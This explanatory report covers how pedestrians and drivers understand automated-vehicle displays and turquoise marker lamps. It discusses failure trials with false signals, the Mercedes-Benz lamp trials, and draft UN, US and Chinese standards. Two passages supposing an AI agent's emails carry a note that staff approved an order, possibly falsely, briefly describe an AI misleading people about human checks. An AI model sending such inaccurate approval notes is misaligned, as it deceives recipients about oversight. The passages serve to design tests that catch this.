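No single form of message works for everyone. Text excludes young children, people who cannot read and many visitors. In Bazilinskyy's survey, people outside English-speaking countries found English text less clear than people in English-speaking countries did, although both groups rated text the clearest form. Symbols and lights help people who cannot read, but not people who are blind.

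Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other signals. One talking car at a quiet crossing could help them a great deal. But if six cars at a junction all announce "stopping", a blind pedestrian may be unable to tell which is speaking, and traffic noise may cover the words. A vibrating phone or watch would avoid the noise, but only for people who carry a compatible device. Designers therefore have to test sounds with several cars present. They also should not treat sound as an optional extra. Marcus's respondents ranked the loudspeaker last, but in their comments they repeatedly called it important for disabled people. Averaging preferences would have removed the only feature that a blind pedestrian could use.

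Deaf people need the visual message to work without sound. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated a text display 3.40 on average for understandability and a human-like display 1.96. A designer who replaced text with friendly eyes to help children might therefore make the car harder for deaf people to understand. A short word with a simple symbol and a sound would reach more people, provided that all three mean the same thing and occur at the same time.

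### What Waymo's cars show

Waymo has tried several of these forms in service. In 2020 it added lit roof domes that showed identifiers so that riders could find the right car. By 2023, according to Tran and colleagues, the domes also showed yellow and green symbols to warn of people crossing or getting in and out, and to alert cyclists when a door was about to open. The cars also had a loudspeaker for addressing emergency responders, and a melodic sound helped riders with low vision find their car. In 2025, Waymo added the legally required reversing beeps.

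Tran and colleagues list no message that tells a pedestrian to walk. The domes mostly show information that people cannot easily get from the car's motion, such as which rider it is for. This is a good choice of content, but Tran and colleagues describe only what the domes show and give no figures on how many people understand it. A driver behind a stopped Waymo could take a pedestrian symbol to mean that someone is crossing or that a passenger is getting out, and should wait in either case. But a cyclist who does not understand the door warning may ride into the door.

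### Running a comprehension test

To find out whether strangers understand a display, designers have to ask them what it means in their own words. A clarity rating isn't enough, because people can feel sure of a wrong answer. Multiple-choice questions are also too easy. In a forced-choice test before Lee's crossing experiment, 20 people matched the pulsing light band with "I am giving way". But on the experiment's virtual road, the band had no effect until people had seen it a dozen times.

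The designer should first write down the display's correct meaning and the misreadings that could hurt someone. The test participants should resemble the people who will meet the car, including some who are old, colour-blind or unable to read the local language well. Each should see the display on a moving car, or at least in a video, at a realistic distance and for no longer than a real encounter lasts. The video should stop before the car's movement reveals what the display means. The designer should then ask an open question, "What does this mean?", followed by "What would you do?"

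Two people who do not know which design is favoured should score the answers separately. They need at least four categories: correct, wrong but harmless, dangerous, and don't know. For a marker lamp, "it's an electric car" is wrong but harmless, while "it has seen me and will stop" is dangerous. The same scoring works for an AI agent's email. If a reader takes "supervised by our staff" to mean that a person checked the order, that answer is dangerous.

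Safety-symbol standards provide a pass mark for comprehension. Under the American standard ANSI Z535.3, a symbol passes if at least 85 per cent of answers are correct and no more than 5 per cent are "critical confusions", meaning dangerous misreadings. For the international standard ISO 3864, researchers usually cite a lower mark of 67 per cent correct. Designers should check the current editions. These marks are for symbols on signs, which people can usually study for longer than a display on a moving car.

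A small test can pass by luck. If 43 of 50 people answer correctly, the score is 86 per cent, just above the American mark. But another 50 people would probably give a somewhat different score. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate, where p is the share correct, n the number of people and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.86 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 74 to 93 per cent, so the display's true score may well be below 85 per cent. At least 48 of the 50 answers would have to be correct for the whole interval to be above 85. In a larger test, a lower percentage is enough. For example, 184 correct out of 200, or 92 per cent, gives an interval from 87 to 95.

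Testing for dangerous misreadings takes even more people, because they are rarer. If two people in 50 give a dangerous answer, that is 4 per cent, which appears to pass, but the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent. Even if none do, it could be as high as 7 per cent. It takes about 75 people with no dangerous answers to bring this upper limit below 5 per cent.

Strangers can also misunderstand plain words. In Bazilinskyy's survey, 17 to 20 per cent of respondents said they would feel safe crossing in front of a car that displayed "DON'T WALK" or "WON'T STOP". Some may have been judging by the photograph, which showed a driver, or answering carelessly for a 20-cent payment. An open question would have shown which of them had misunderstood the words.

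The designer should then repeat the test with the same people after a few encounters, and again some weeks later. A light band that scores 40 per cent at first and 95 per cent after ten encounters might suit a factory where the same staff meet the same vehicles every day, but the first score matters more on a street full of tourists.

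## Testing what people do when the signal is wrong

A display that passes a comprehension test can still get someone hurt. If its message is wrong, people who understand and trust it are more likely to step into the road than people who didn't notice it. Designers therefore also need failure trials, in which researchers deliberately show a wrong signal and record whether people follow it.

### The false light band

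Kaleefathullah and colleagues ran two failure trials in a University of Leeds pedestrian simulator, a room 9 metres long and 4 metres wide. Participants wore motion-tracked glasses, walked freely and could see their own bodies. They stood at a virtual single-lane road, and a car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h.

The 60 participants, students and university staff aged 18 to 35, each met the car 50 times. It had a thick white band of light around its top edges and grille, which pulsed when the car was yielding. The consent form explained that the car was yielding if the light was on, and might or might not yield if it was off. In every 12 ordinary encounters, the car stopped with the light on six times, stopped with it off twice and drove past with it off four times. Before the first failure, at encounter 37, participants had seen the light on 18 times in the main experiment, and the car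 had stopped each time.

In the failure trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived in under three seconds. The researchers kept results from 53 people, of whom 19 (roughly 35 per cent) were on the road when the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them. Others noticed that it was not slowing and stepped back, so the count may leave out people who followed the light but got off the road in time.

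General carelessness does not explain this, because only four of the 53 had been on the road in the 12 earlier encounters in which the car drove past with its light off.

The researchers excluded seven participants who were on the road or already across it in more than 6 of the 18 encounters in which the car did not stop. One had done this 17 times. Excluding them was reasonable, since people who walk in front of any car reveal little about the light. The results were generally the same with all 60 participants included. But the 18 encounters included the two failure trials, so following the false light counted towards exclusion. Counting only the 16 ordinary encounters would have avoided this.

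The written explanation matters more, because the experimenters had told participants what the light meant and so gave them good reason to believe it. A pedestrian who meets such a car for the first time has no such assurance unless a public campaign has explained the display.

The light normally came on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the other half. The researchers expected the early light to make people rely on the display more, but at the first failure about the same share of each group was on the road (10 of 28 people with the early light and 9 of 25 with the late light). The late-light result is more worrying because, throughout the main experiment, those participants had seen the light only on a car that was already slowing, so they could have noticed at once that something was wrong.

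Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each encounter. In the failure trials, average trust fell to around 2 and perceived risk rose to around 8. These ratings largely returned to their earlier levels as soon as the light worked again, although the early-light group trusted it somewhat less than before. Both groups also entered the road later.

After 12 more ordinary encounters, the light failed again. None of the 28 people in the early-light group were on the road, but 5 of the 25 in the late-light group were. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that an early light gives people time to check that the car is braking and still cross sooner than they would without it, whereas with a late light, checking takes up most of the time saved. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the groups differed by only five people. The true rate in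 the early-light group could still be as high as 12 per cent. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing an early light.

### False symbols and repeated faults

In a smaller experiment, all nine people who saw a false signal waited instead of stepping into the road. For *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people aged 18 to 80 each encounter a virtual car 12 times. The car's grille showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not, and the researchers explained both symbols beforehand. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth encounter.

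This result offers limited reassurance because only four or five people saw the dangerous error, a green figure on a car that drove on. The researchers alternated it with another error, a yellow hand on a car that stopped. Even if 35 per cent of pedestrians would follow a false green figure, there would be a 12 to 18 per cent chance that none of those four or five did. Participants had also seen the true green figure only about four times by then, so they had little time to learn to rely on it.

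The people who saw a yellow hand on a stopped car also stayed where they were and said the hand was the reason. They followed the display even though it conflicted with the car's movement. This error only delayed them, so a display that may be faulty should default to "wait" or go blank, as long as people do not take a blank display to mean the way is clear.

Afterwards, seven of the nine participants who had seen the faulty display said that the car had behaved as expected, and nobody told the experimenter that it had made a mistake. Yet trust had dropped during the ninth encounter, before recovering in the tenth. A company that relies on public complaints to find faults would probably miss many of them.

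Repeated faults reduce trust more. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed videos of a car in a car park to 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. Participants imagined crossing an empty parking space in front of the car. A steady cyan light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would give way. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 out of 7 after 18 videos with correct signals, then fell to 4.04 after another 18, six of which had wrong signals.

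Older participants trusted the light more than younger ones did (mean ratings of 5.17 and 4.29) and felt safer. Their ratings of its usefulness also fell less after the faults. Hensch and colleagues suggest that older participants may have found it harder to keep track of how often the light had failed over 18 videos. If older people also relied more on a false signal, the consequences could be serious, since they take longer to react and are more likely to suffer severe injuries. The ratings are a reason to include older people in failure trials. But nobody in the study had to cross, even in a simulator, so the ratings do not show that older people are more likely to step into the road.

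In three of the wrong videos, the steady light stayed on while the car turned into the space the participant meant to cross. The steady light was correct, because the car was driving itself, but the sweeping light failed to come on. Someone who has learned to expect the sweeping light before a turn may take its absence to mean that the car will drive past. Failure trials should therefore include missing signals as well as false ones.

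### Three faults with different remedies

Someone at the kerb may not be able to tell a broken signal from a correct one meant for someone else. A correct signal can also hide another danger. These problems need different remedies.

A signal is broken if it contradicts what the car does. A "stopping" message might stay on as the car pulls away, or the car might signal a stop and then not make it because the software replans. A turquoise marker lamp for automated driving might stay on while a person is driving. Engineers can find many of these faults by comparing the car's records of its lamps, brakes and driving mode. They can prevent some by programming the car to complete any stop it has signalled.

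Suppose a car lights its band for a man waiting 30 metres beyond a woman at the kerb. It will stop for him as signalled, but it will drive past her first. Comparing records of the lamp and the brakes will not reveal this problem, because the two agree. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that their failure trial resembles this case, and recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for somebody else. That is worth doing, but a pedestrian who knows this still can't tell whom the light is for. It would help more to forbid the car from signalling a stop while anyone could step out between it and the place where it will stop.

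The third fault arises when a car stops for a pedestrian and correctly signals this, but a car in the next lane does not stop. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in virtual reality with 45 people aged 20 to 28. Participants faced two lanes of automated cars moving at 14 km/h. In each of 18 crossings, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not. The cars either had no display, displayed instructions ("walk" or "stop") or displayed their own movement ("braking" or "driving").

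Ye and colleagues counted participants as misled if they looked only briefly at the cars that were not stopping and also waited an unusually short time before crossing those cars' lane. The researchers based the cut-offs on crossings in which the cars giving way had no display.

| Lane giving way | Display on cars in the other lane | Misled by "walk" (of 45) | Misled by "braking" (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
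| Far | None | 24 | 5 |
| Near | None | 19 | 7 |
| Far | Instruction or description | 4 or 21, depending on the type | 3 or 5, depending on the type |
| Near | Instruction or description | 2 with either type | 13 or 14, depending on the type |

Participants whom the displays misled did not necessarily walk in front of a car, because people can look briefly and still judge a gap correctly. But they more often had serious conflicts, in which less than 1.5 seconds separated them from a car where their paths crossed. Displays also reduced this safety margin overall. In the near lane, it averaged 2.6 seconds when no car had a display, and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with the various combinations of displays.

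The instruction misled far more people than the description when the cars that were not stopping had no display. This supports using vehicle-centred messages, especially because cars with displays will share the road with older cars for many years. In the bottom row, however, the description misled more people than the instruction. Ye and colleagues suggest that people depend less on one car's message when the other lane has messages too, and that instructions may cause less confusion because they are easier to interpret. Even so, fitting every car with a display would not reliably prevent these mistakes, since "walk" on the far car still misled 21 people in one combination with displays in both lanes.

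A car cannot control the traffic beside it. It could withhold its message when it detects another vehicle approaching, but pedestrians might then start to assume that the message means every lane is clear. The car's sensors cannot guarantee that, particularly when a lorry blocks their view.

### Running a failure test

A designer can test all three faults in much the same way:

1. List the faults the system can produce, including missing signals. For each one, write down what the display shows, what the car does and what a person might wrongly do.
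2. Recruit people who resemble those on the street, including older people. Tell them only what the public will know. If the operator plans to explain the display publicly, test one group with the explanation and another without it.
3. Let participants meet the working signal often enough to come to rely on it. Mix in cars without displays and cars that do not stop, so that people have a reason to watch the road.
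4. Make the signal fail once, without warning. Show a comparison group the same car movement with no signal.
5. Record whether people look at the car, step off the kerb and are still on the road when it arrives. Ask for trust ratings afterwards.
6. Return to the working signal for a while, then make it fail again. Analyse this second failure separately, because participants now know that the signal can be wrong.
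7. Before starting, fix the exclusion rule, the number of participants and the result that would require a redesign.

The simulated street also has to suit the fault being tested. If the signal is meant for someone else, the street needs a second pedestrian further along the road. If the signal hides another danger, the street needs a second lane, with some cars that have no display.

These tests need many participants, because only the first failure surprises a person, so adding crossings per person would not help. The 19 of 53 people on the road in Leeds give a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 49 per cent. A designer would need about 140 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new display had cut the share from 35 to 20 per cent.

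A similar test works for emails from an AI agent. A clerk at the mill might process 20 orders from the bakery, each with a correct note that someone on staff approved the quantity. The next order carries the same note but asks for 600 sacks instead of 60. The test checks whether the clerk telephones the bakery before loading the flour. The note might be false, refer to last week's order, or be true while the delivery address is wrong. The mill can safely run this test at a real desk because a supervisor can stop the lorry.

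### From a test result to a risk on the street

The share of people who follow a false signal says little about risk until it is combined with how often the signal misleads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a display misleads in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and that 35 per cent of people follow it:

100,000 encounters × 1/10,000 × 0.35 = 3.5 people

Out of 100,000 encounters, 10 would involve a misleading signal, and on average 3.5 people would step out.

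Across the whole interval from Leeds, 24 to 49 per cent, the answer ranges only from 2.4 to 4.9 people. The failure rate matters far more, since the result would be 35 people at 1 in 1,000 and 0.035 at 1 in a million. An operator would need about 30,000 encounters without a misleading signal to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a signal misleads less than once in 10,000 encounters. For broken signals, much of this evidence can come from the car's own records. For the other two faults, someone also has to check who else was at the kerb and what the traffic in the next lane was doing.

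Not everyone who steps out will be hit. A car braking hard from 48 km/h on a dry road can stop in about 11 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. But emergency braking may not be an independent safeguard, because a car that fails to detect the woman at the kerb may both signal to the man beyond her and fail to brake for her.

The 35 per cent was measured in a simulator, and the rate on a street could be higher or lower. Several features of the experiment probably raised it. Nobody could get hurt, and the simulator had no sound, so participants could not hear that the car was not slowing. The researchers had made the light brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests. Every participant was there to cross, whereas many people who see a car's display on a street are walking past. Other differences could make the rate higher on a street, where pedestrians may have seen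 a display work for months, may be looking at their phones, and may follow someone else into the road.

The ordinary encounters in Leeds show how much behaviour in a simulator can differ from behaviour on a street. Before the first failure, the 53 participants had a total of 636 encounters with a car that drove past with its light off. In four of these, or about one in 160, the participant was on the road in front of the car. At that rate, someone who met two such cars a day would be on the road in front of one about once every 80 days. The rate would be higher if it included the seven people the researchers excluded.

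A simulator is better for comparing displays under the same conditions than for estimating how often people would follow a false display on the street. If 35 per cent of people in a simulator follow one false display and 10 per cent follow another, the second is probably safer on the street too, provided that it fails no more often. To estimate the rate on the street, an operator would have to record how often people step out after a signal and how hard the car then has to brake, and compare this with similar cars without displays at the same crossings.

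## Deciding whether to mark a vehicle as automated

A marker lamp gives people less information than the displays in those tests, because it shows only that the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. Whether to fit one depends on what people can do with that fact and whether knowing it makes them behave worse.

### Who would use the lamp

Police have the clearest use for a marking that shows a car is in automated mode. An officer who sees a woman in the driver's seat watching a film cannot tell from the next lane whether she is supposed to be driving. California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), a bulletin for officers, explains that the person in the driver's seat of a car in automated mode is a "fallback-ready user", not a driver, and is exempt from several provisions of the state's vehicle code. An officer who sees the lamp can leave the woman alone instead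 of having to stop the car or guess.

Even with the lamp, the officer cannot be sure that the woman is awake and able to take over, or that she hasn't stuck turquoise lights on a Level 2 car. If fakes became common, officers would have to stop cars with the lamp as well as cars without it. The lamp matters less on a robotaxi, because officers can see that the driver's seat is empty and need the lamp only to rule out a remote driver.

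Other drivers might find the lamp reassuring, but it shows that the system is on, not that it is driving well. Betz, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the 16th International Symposium on Automotive Lighting*, therefore go too far when they argue that an inattentive driver is a danger at Level 2 but that others need not worry at Level 3, because the system is in control. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes San Francisco residents who had seen driverless cars run stop signs or fail to yield at crossings. The lamp would be a warning to the resident who wrote, "I constantly see them signal one direction then proceed in another."

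Pedestrians would get less from the lamp, because it does not help them decide when to cross. Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, found that showing the automated status explained to pedestrians why a car had no driver. Adding the car's intent brought further improvement, but pedestrians saw information about what the car had perceived as a gimmick.

A September 2026 proposal to the UN task force on automated vehicle signalling, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists further purposes for marking: social acceptance, traffic management, enforcement and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles. For marking to help emergency vehicles pass, ambulance crews would need to know how automated cars respond to a siren, which may vary by manufacturer.

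### The Mercedes-Benz trials

At the end of 2023, California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to test turquoise marker lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. California's permit was for studying how other road users interact with the lamps. It required Mercedes-Benz to own the test cars and keep a qualified employee in the driver's seat. On the road, the company could light the lamps only while Drive Pilot was engaged, and it had to disable them if the permit lapsed.

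In March 2025, the Stuttgart Regional Council granted an exemption that lets test cars use the lamps throughout Germany, initially until July 2028. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025), one purpose of the lamps is to help police tell whether a driver may do things other than drive. But if only test drivers use the lamps, a trial cannot show whether they help police distinguish a driver who is lawfully watching a film from one who is doing so carelessly.

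Betz and colleagues, who all work for Mercedes-Benz, report data recorded by five cars in California. The cars drove for 322 hours in automated mode at up to 40 miles per hour, sometimes with the lamps on and sometimes off. The team measured how closely other drivers followed. It also counted harsh braking and cut-ins, but only those it attributed to aggressive driving.

| California trial | Lamps off | Lamps on |
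|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the car behind, in feet | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| Average gap to the car behind, in seconds | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| Aggressive events | 36 in 140.8 hours | 52 in 180.7 hours |
| Aggressive events per hour | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Betz and colleagues conclude that drivers left more room when the lamps were on. The average gap was about a foot longer, but it was shorter in seconds. These can both be true if traffic was moving about 5 per cent faster with the lamps on. The gap in seconds matters more for safety, because it is the time the driver behind has to react. The paper's chart of gaps in seconds also shows fewer short gaps with the lamps on, which is hard to reconcile with a shorter average. The trial is therefore not good evidence that the lamps make drivers leave more room.

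The team also concluded that the lamps had no effect on aggressive behaviour, because the two rates did not differ significantly. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial rise. If the events were independent of one another, a 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates is:

exp( ln(0.288/0.256) ± 1.96 × √(1/52 + 1/36) ) = 0.74 to 1.72

With the lamps on, aggressive events may have been anywhere from 26 per cent less common to 72 per cent more common. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise, Mercedes-Benz would have needed about 1,700 hours with the lamps on and 1,700 with them off, more than ten times what it recorded.

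In Germany, two cars, one with the lamps and one without, drove for about 335 hours in automated mode at up to 95 km/h. The team found no significant difference between the two cars in how the gap behind the car changed two or four seconds after the system took over. Test drivers in the car with lamps also noted anything unusual. In the half of the recordings analysed so far, people in passing cars glanced across, and on five occasions an overtaking driver slowed down to look. The driver of one following car took photographs and gestured.

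Test drivers reported no critical events in 169 hours with the lamps on. This suggests that such events are not frequent, but if they happened once every 56 hours on average, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time.

A bigger limitation is that very few people on those roads could have known what a turquoise lamp meant, and someone who does not know that a car is automated cannot take advantage of that. The trials therefore tested how drivers react to an unfamiliar light rather than one they understood. Betz and colleagues recommend educating the public because some people they surveyed were confused about the lamps' purpose. Education would make the lamps more useful, but it would also teach people which cars they can safely cut in front of.

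That survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and covered 1,767 American road users and 39 law enforcement officers. Of the road users, 63 per cent liked the idea of making automated mode recognisable and 23 per cent were neutral. Support was higher at the end of the questionnaire than at the beginning, either because people had come to understand the lamps or because they had been swayed by a carmaker's questions. Among the officers, 71 per cent supported the idea and 12 per cent opposed it. These figures are rough because the survey included so few officers, and approval does not show that the lamps would help officers decide whom to stop. Mercedes-Benz could have tested this by showing officers videos of cars with and without the lamps.

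Dnistran reported in January 2026, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, that Mercedes-Benz had temporarily dropped Drive Pilot. According to WardsAuto, the company is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour.

### How people treat a car they know is automated

People often behave normally around a car they believe is driving itself if it drives normally. At Stanford, nearly everyone crossed as usual in front of the car with the hidden driver, although most of those interviewed believed it was driving itself. The Dutch study found changes in behaviour, so the Stanford result may not be typical.

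Many people want to know whether a vehicle is automated even if they feel safe around it. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), 37 cyclists encountered an automated vehicle. Most felt safe, partly because it was slow and the setting was controlled. Most also wanted to be able to tell automated vehicles from others, partly to predict their behaviour and to establish who is accountable after a crash. A smaller group saw no need, because they trusted the system, thought a mark might distract them, or preferred to treat all vehicles alike.

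People do not always notice that an unmarked vehicle is automated. In experiments with a real automated car, *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) found that some pedestrians could not tell that it was autonomous, and took this as support for a marker lamp. But this is a problem only if recognising an automated car would help. Only 12.5 per cent of the pedestrians thought the car's light signals were noticeable, and none knew what they meant. Most people crossing in a group did not look at the traffic once somebody else was on the crossing, so they would not have seen a lamp even if they had been taught its meaning.

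None of these studies isolates the effect of marking a vehicle as automated. When a car's driver is hidden, the seat appears empty, which suggests that the car is automated but also prevents eye contact. The California trial came closer, because the same cars drove with the lamps on and off and always had a person at the wheel, but the public didn't understand what the lamps meant.

### Taking advantage of a cautious car

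If people know that a car will always give way, they can save time by going first. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) calls this "right-of-way bullying" and reports that people did it in an online experiment with a simplified driving task. The paper also tests a remedy based on a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. When the car adapted its driving to penalise bullying, people repeated the bullying significantly less often.

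Someone driving online cannot be hurt, so bullying may be rarer on a real road. The remedy may also work less well there, because a driver who cuts in knows that the car must brake to avoid a crash, regardless of any strategy for discouraging him. The researchers left open how their method would fit with a car's built-in safety rules.

Passengers in Wuhan have described something similar in real traffic. One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the robotaxi does not compete for lanes and that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". This is one passenger's impression, and another remarked that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield to you anyway. To find out how much of the problem is due to automation, researchers would have to compare robotaxis with equally cautious human drivers on the same streets.

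Hostility toward automated vehicles can become violent. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo taxi. Waymo's cars are easy to identify without a marker lamp because they have conspicuous sensors and an empty driver's seat, so a lamp would add little to this risk for robotaxis.

The risk is greater for a private car that otherwise looks ordinary. A driver trying to push into a queue of 20 cars could use the lamp to pick out the one that is sure to brake. The person in that car may be reading when it brakes. Owners might want a switch to turn the lamp off, but then police could no longer infer from a dark lamp that somebody should be watching the road.

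### From what people say to what they do

The largest survey on marker lamps suggests that marking a car would greatly change behaviour. China submitted it to the UN task force in November 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the survey had 4,865 respondents in 26 provinces, and 83.6 per cent supported fitting the lamps to cars with an ADS. Of the pedestrians, 72.3 per cent reported hesitating when they see such a car, while 64.0 per cent of drivers agreed they would change lanes to keep away and 78.1 per cent of cyclists agreed they would slow down.

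Someone who distrusts automated cars has a good reason to want them marked, so high support for the lamps does not mean that people accept the cars. Support may also be weak, since only 26.1 per cent of respondents would accept a higher vehicle price. A Japanese survey found similar opinions among drivers in Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany. Fewer than 10 per cent in each country opposed the lamps, and some opponents feared pranks, interference or theft. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) records that after Japan presented these results in April 2025, the chair of the UN's lighting group encouraged the task force to draft a regulation.

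The survey figures for behaviour probably overstate what people would do. Agreeing with a statement about changing lanes is easier than finding a gap in heavy traffic, and many respondents may have been imagining a car they had never encountered. At Stanford, where people did encounter one, about 3 per cent clearly avoided it. The comparison is rough, because hesitating is a milder reaction than avoidance and the two groups differ in many ways. But people's accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable in the Duke University test, where far more people said a display made crossing easier than said they had used it.

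The Mercedes-Benz trials do not refute the Chinese drivers, even though the gap behind the cars barely changed. The trials measured only drivers who stayed behind the car, not those who moved to another lane. The California analysis also left out gaps longer than 2.5 seconds, so it would have missed drivers who fell well back. A better measure would be how often drivers behind the car change lanes.

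The difference matters because changing lanes is riskier than hesitating at a kerb. If 50 drivers an hour come up behind a marked car and 64 per cent of them change lanes because of the lamp, that adds 32 lane changes an hour, compared with two or three if 5 per cent do.

The survey and the reports from Wuhan may both be right. Most drivers could keep away from automated cars while a few seek them out to bully them, and a questionnaire is more likely to pick up the first group because few people will admit to bullying. An average can hide this split. If nine drivers each drop back a little and the tenth cuts in sharply, the average gap grows even though the road becomes more dangerous.

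### Whether the public should be told

People who share a road with an automated car bear some of its risk without having agreed to it. They can reasonably argue that they should know whether a car is driving itself, even if knowing prevents no crashes. They could then keep their distance if they wish, and complain to the manufacturer instead of blaming the person in the seat. Britain requires learner drivers to display L plates, even though other drivers may react with impatience as well as patience. A company that hides the automation because it fears how people will react denies them the chance to use their own judgement.

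One argument against marking is that drivers already have to allow for tired, lost or drunk drivers without knowing which cars they are in. This general caution protects everyone. A lamp marking a car as automated encourages drivers to replace that caution with guesses about one kind of car, and their guesses will differ. One driver moves away, another follows closely because she expects the computer to react well, and a third cuts in. Other drivers should not need to treat a system differently if it is safe enough for public roads, and a lamp will not fix an unsafe one.

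The public has a strong claim to know who is responsible for a car, but there are ways to meet it without a lamp. A permanent marking can identify the company, and the car's records can show later whether the ADS was driving. Police, however, need to know this while the car is moving. A short-range radio message could tell police in a patrol car without telling everyone else, but it would need new equipment and would not inform a worried driver in the next lane.

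The case for a lamp is therefore strongest for Level 3 cars, where the person in the driver's seat may lawfully look away. It is weak for robotaxis, which people can usually recognise already. Police, however, can rely on the lamp only if every Level 3 car has one. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes the US proposal of October 2026, under which the lamps would be optional. An officer who saw someone in the driver's seat watching a film, with no lamp lit, still could not tell whether that person was breaking the law.

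Before making the lamps compulsory, a regulator should test them where people know what they mean. It could run a public campaign in one region to explain the lamps, then have the same cars drive with them on or off on randomly chosen days. Reviewers who don't know whether the lamps were on should count cut-ins, lane changes and harsh braking from video with the lamps masked. The regulator should repeat the count after a year, when drivers have had time to learn how the cars respond. It should also decide in advance how large a rise in cut-ins would outweigh the benefit of sparing people a traffic stop when they are lawfully watching a film in an automated car.

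## Setting one standard for marker lamps

A turquoise lamp is useful to a police officer only if it means the same thing on every make of car. A standard has to specify the lamp's colour, brightness and position, when it comes on, and which vehicles may carry it. SAE International has published a voluntary standard, and the UN, the United States and China are drafting rules. All of them chose turquoise, but they differ on what a lit lamp means.

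### How far the drafts have got

The oldest text is SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), known as J3134. SAE issued it in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It gives guidelines on how the lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on. J3134 is a recommended practice, so it is binding only if a regulator writes it into law.

The UN's lighting group wants a regulation covering both the lamp and its installation. At the group's October 2025 session, Japan's representative pressed it to finish the text by mid-2026, when the UN expected to complete its rules for automated driving systems, according to the session report filed with a briefing from SAE (2025). The group missed that date. A June 2026 draft from GTB, an international body of lighting experts, would have made front and rear lamps compulsory, according to GlobalAutoRegs.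 By 7 September, the working draft covered lamps only if a manufacturer chose to fit them, and GlobalAutoRegs notes a tentative clause that would let countries prohibit them. The task force was still receiving evidence in November, when China submitted its survey.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a proposal on 23 October 2026 to allow cyan marker lamps by amending Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, the federal rule for vehicle lighting. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026) lists the proposal as Federal Register document 2026-21794. The Federal Register published it on 26 October, and comments were due by 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). NHTSA has not yet decided whether to issue a final rule. It has not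 quantified any safety benefit, and it considers the evidence too limited to make the lamps compulsory.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its draft three days before NHTSA's announcement. The ministry is taking comments until 19 December 2026 and proposes a start date of 1 January 2028, according to 刘 (2026), *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯*, in the newspaper National Business Daily. The draft is a mandatory national standard, but the lamps are optional. A carmaker that fits them must meet every requirement, a drafter told China's state broadcaster in 央广网 (2026), *智驾“小蓝灯”谁能装？*.

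| | UN working draft | US proposal | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| Are lamps compulsory? | No (yes in a June draft) | No | No |
| Colour | Blue-green | Cyan | Blue-green |
| When the lamps are on | While an ADS does the driving | While an ADS drives and no occupant has to watch the road | While a system at Level 3 or above is active |
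| Next step | Agreement on open points | NHTSA's decision | End of comments on 19 December |

A separate Chinese safety standard for Level 3 and 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to a Securities Daily article, 张 (2026), *小蓝灯停了L3近了 智驾标准配套工作持续完善*. The lighting standard now in force does not permit blue-green lamps, so unless the ministry brings the new lamp rules forward, carmakers could spend six months selling Level 3 cars that they cannot lawfully mark.

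### Colour and brightness

"Turquoise", "cyan" and "blue-green" are loose names, and two manufacturers could use the same one for visibly different lights. A lighting standard avoids this by drawing a boundary on a chromaticity chart, where two numbers describe a light's colour regardless of its brightness. A laboratory can then measure whether a lamp's colour falls inside the boundary. The Chinese draft sets such limits. *美国交通安全管理局抄国产车作业？* (快科技, 2026) reports that the US draft takes its definition from SAE J578, an existing colour standard. If the two boundaries differ, a lamp could pass in one country and fail in the other.

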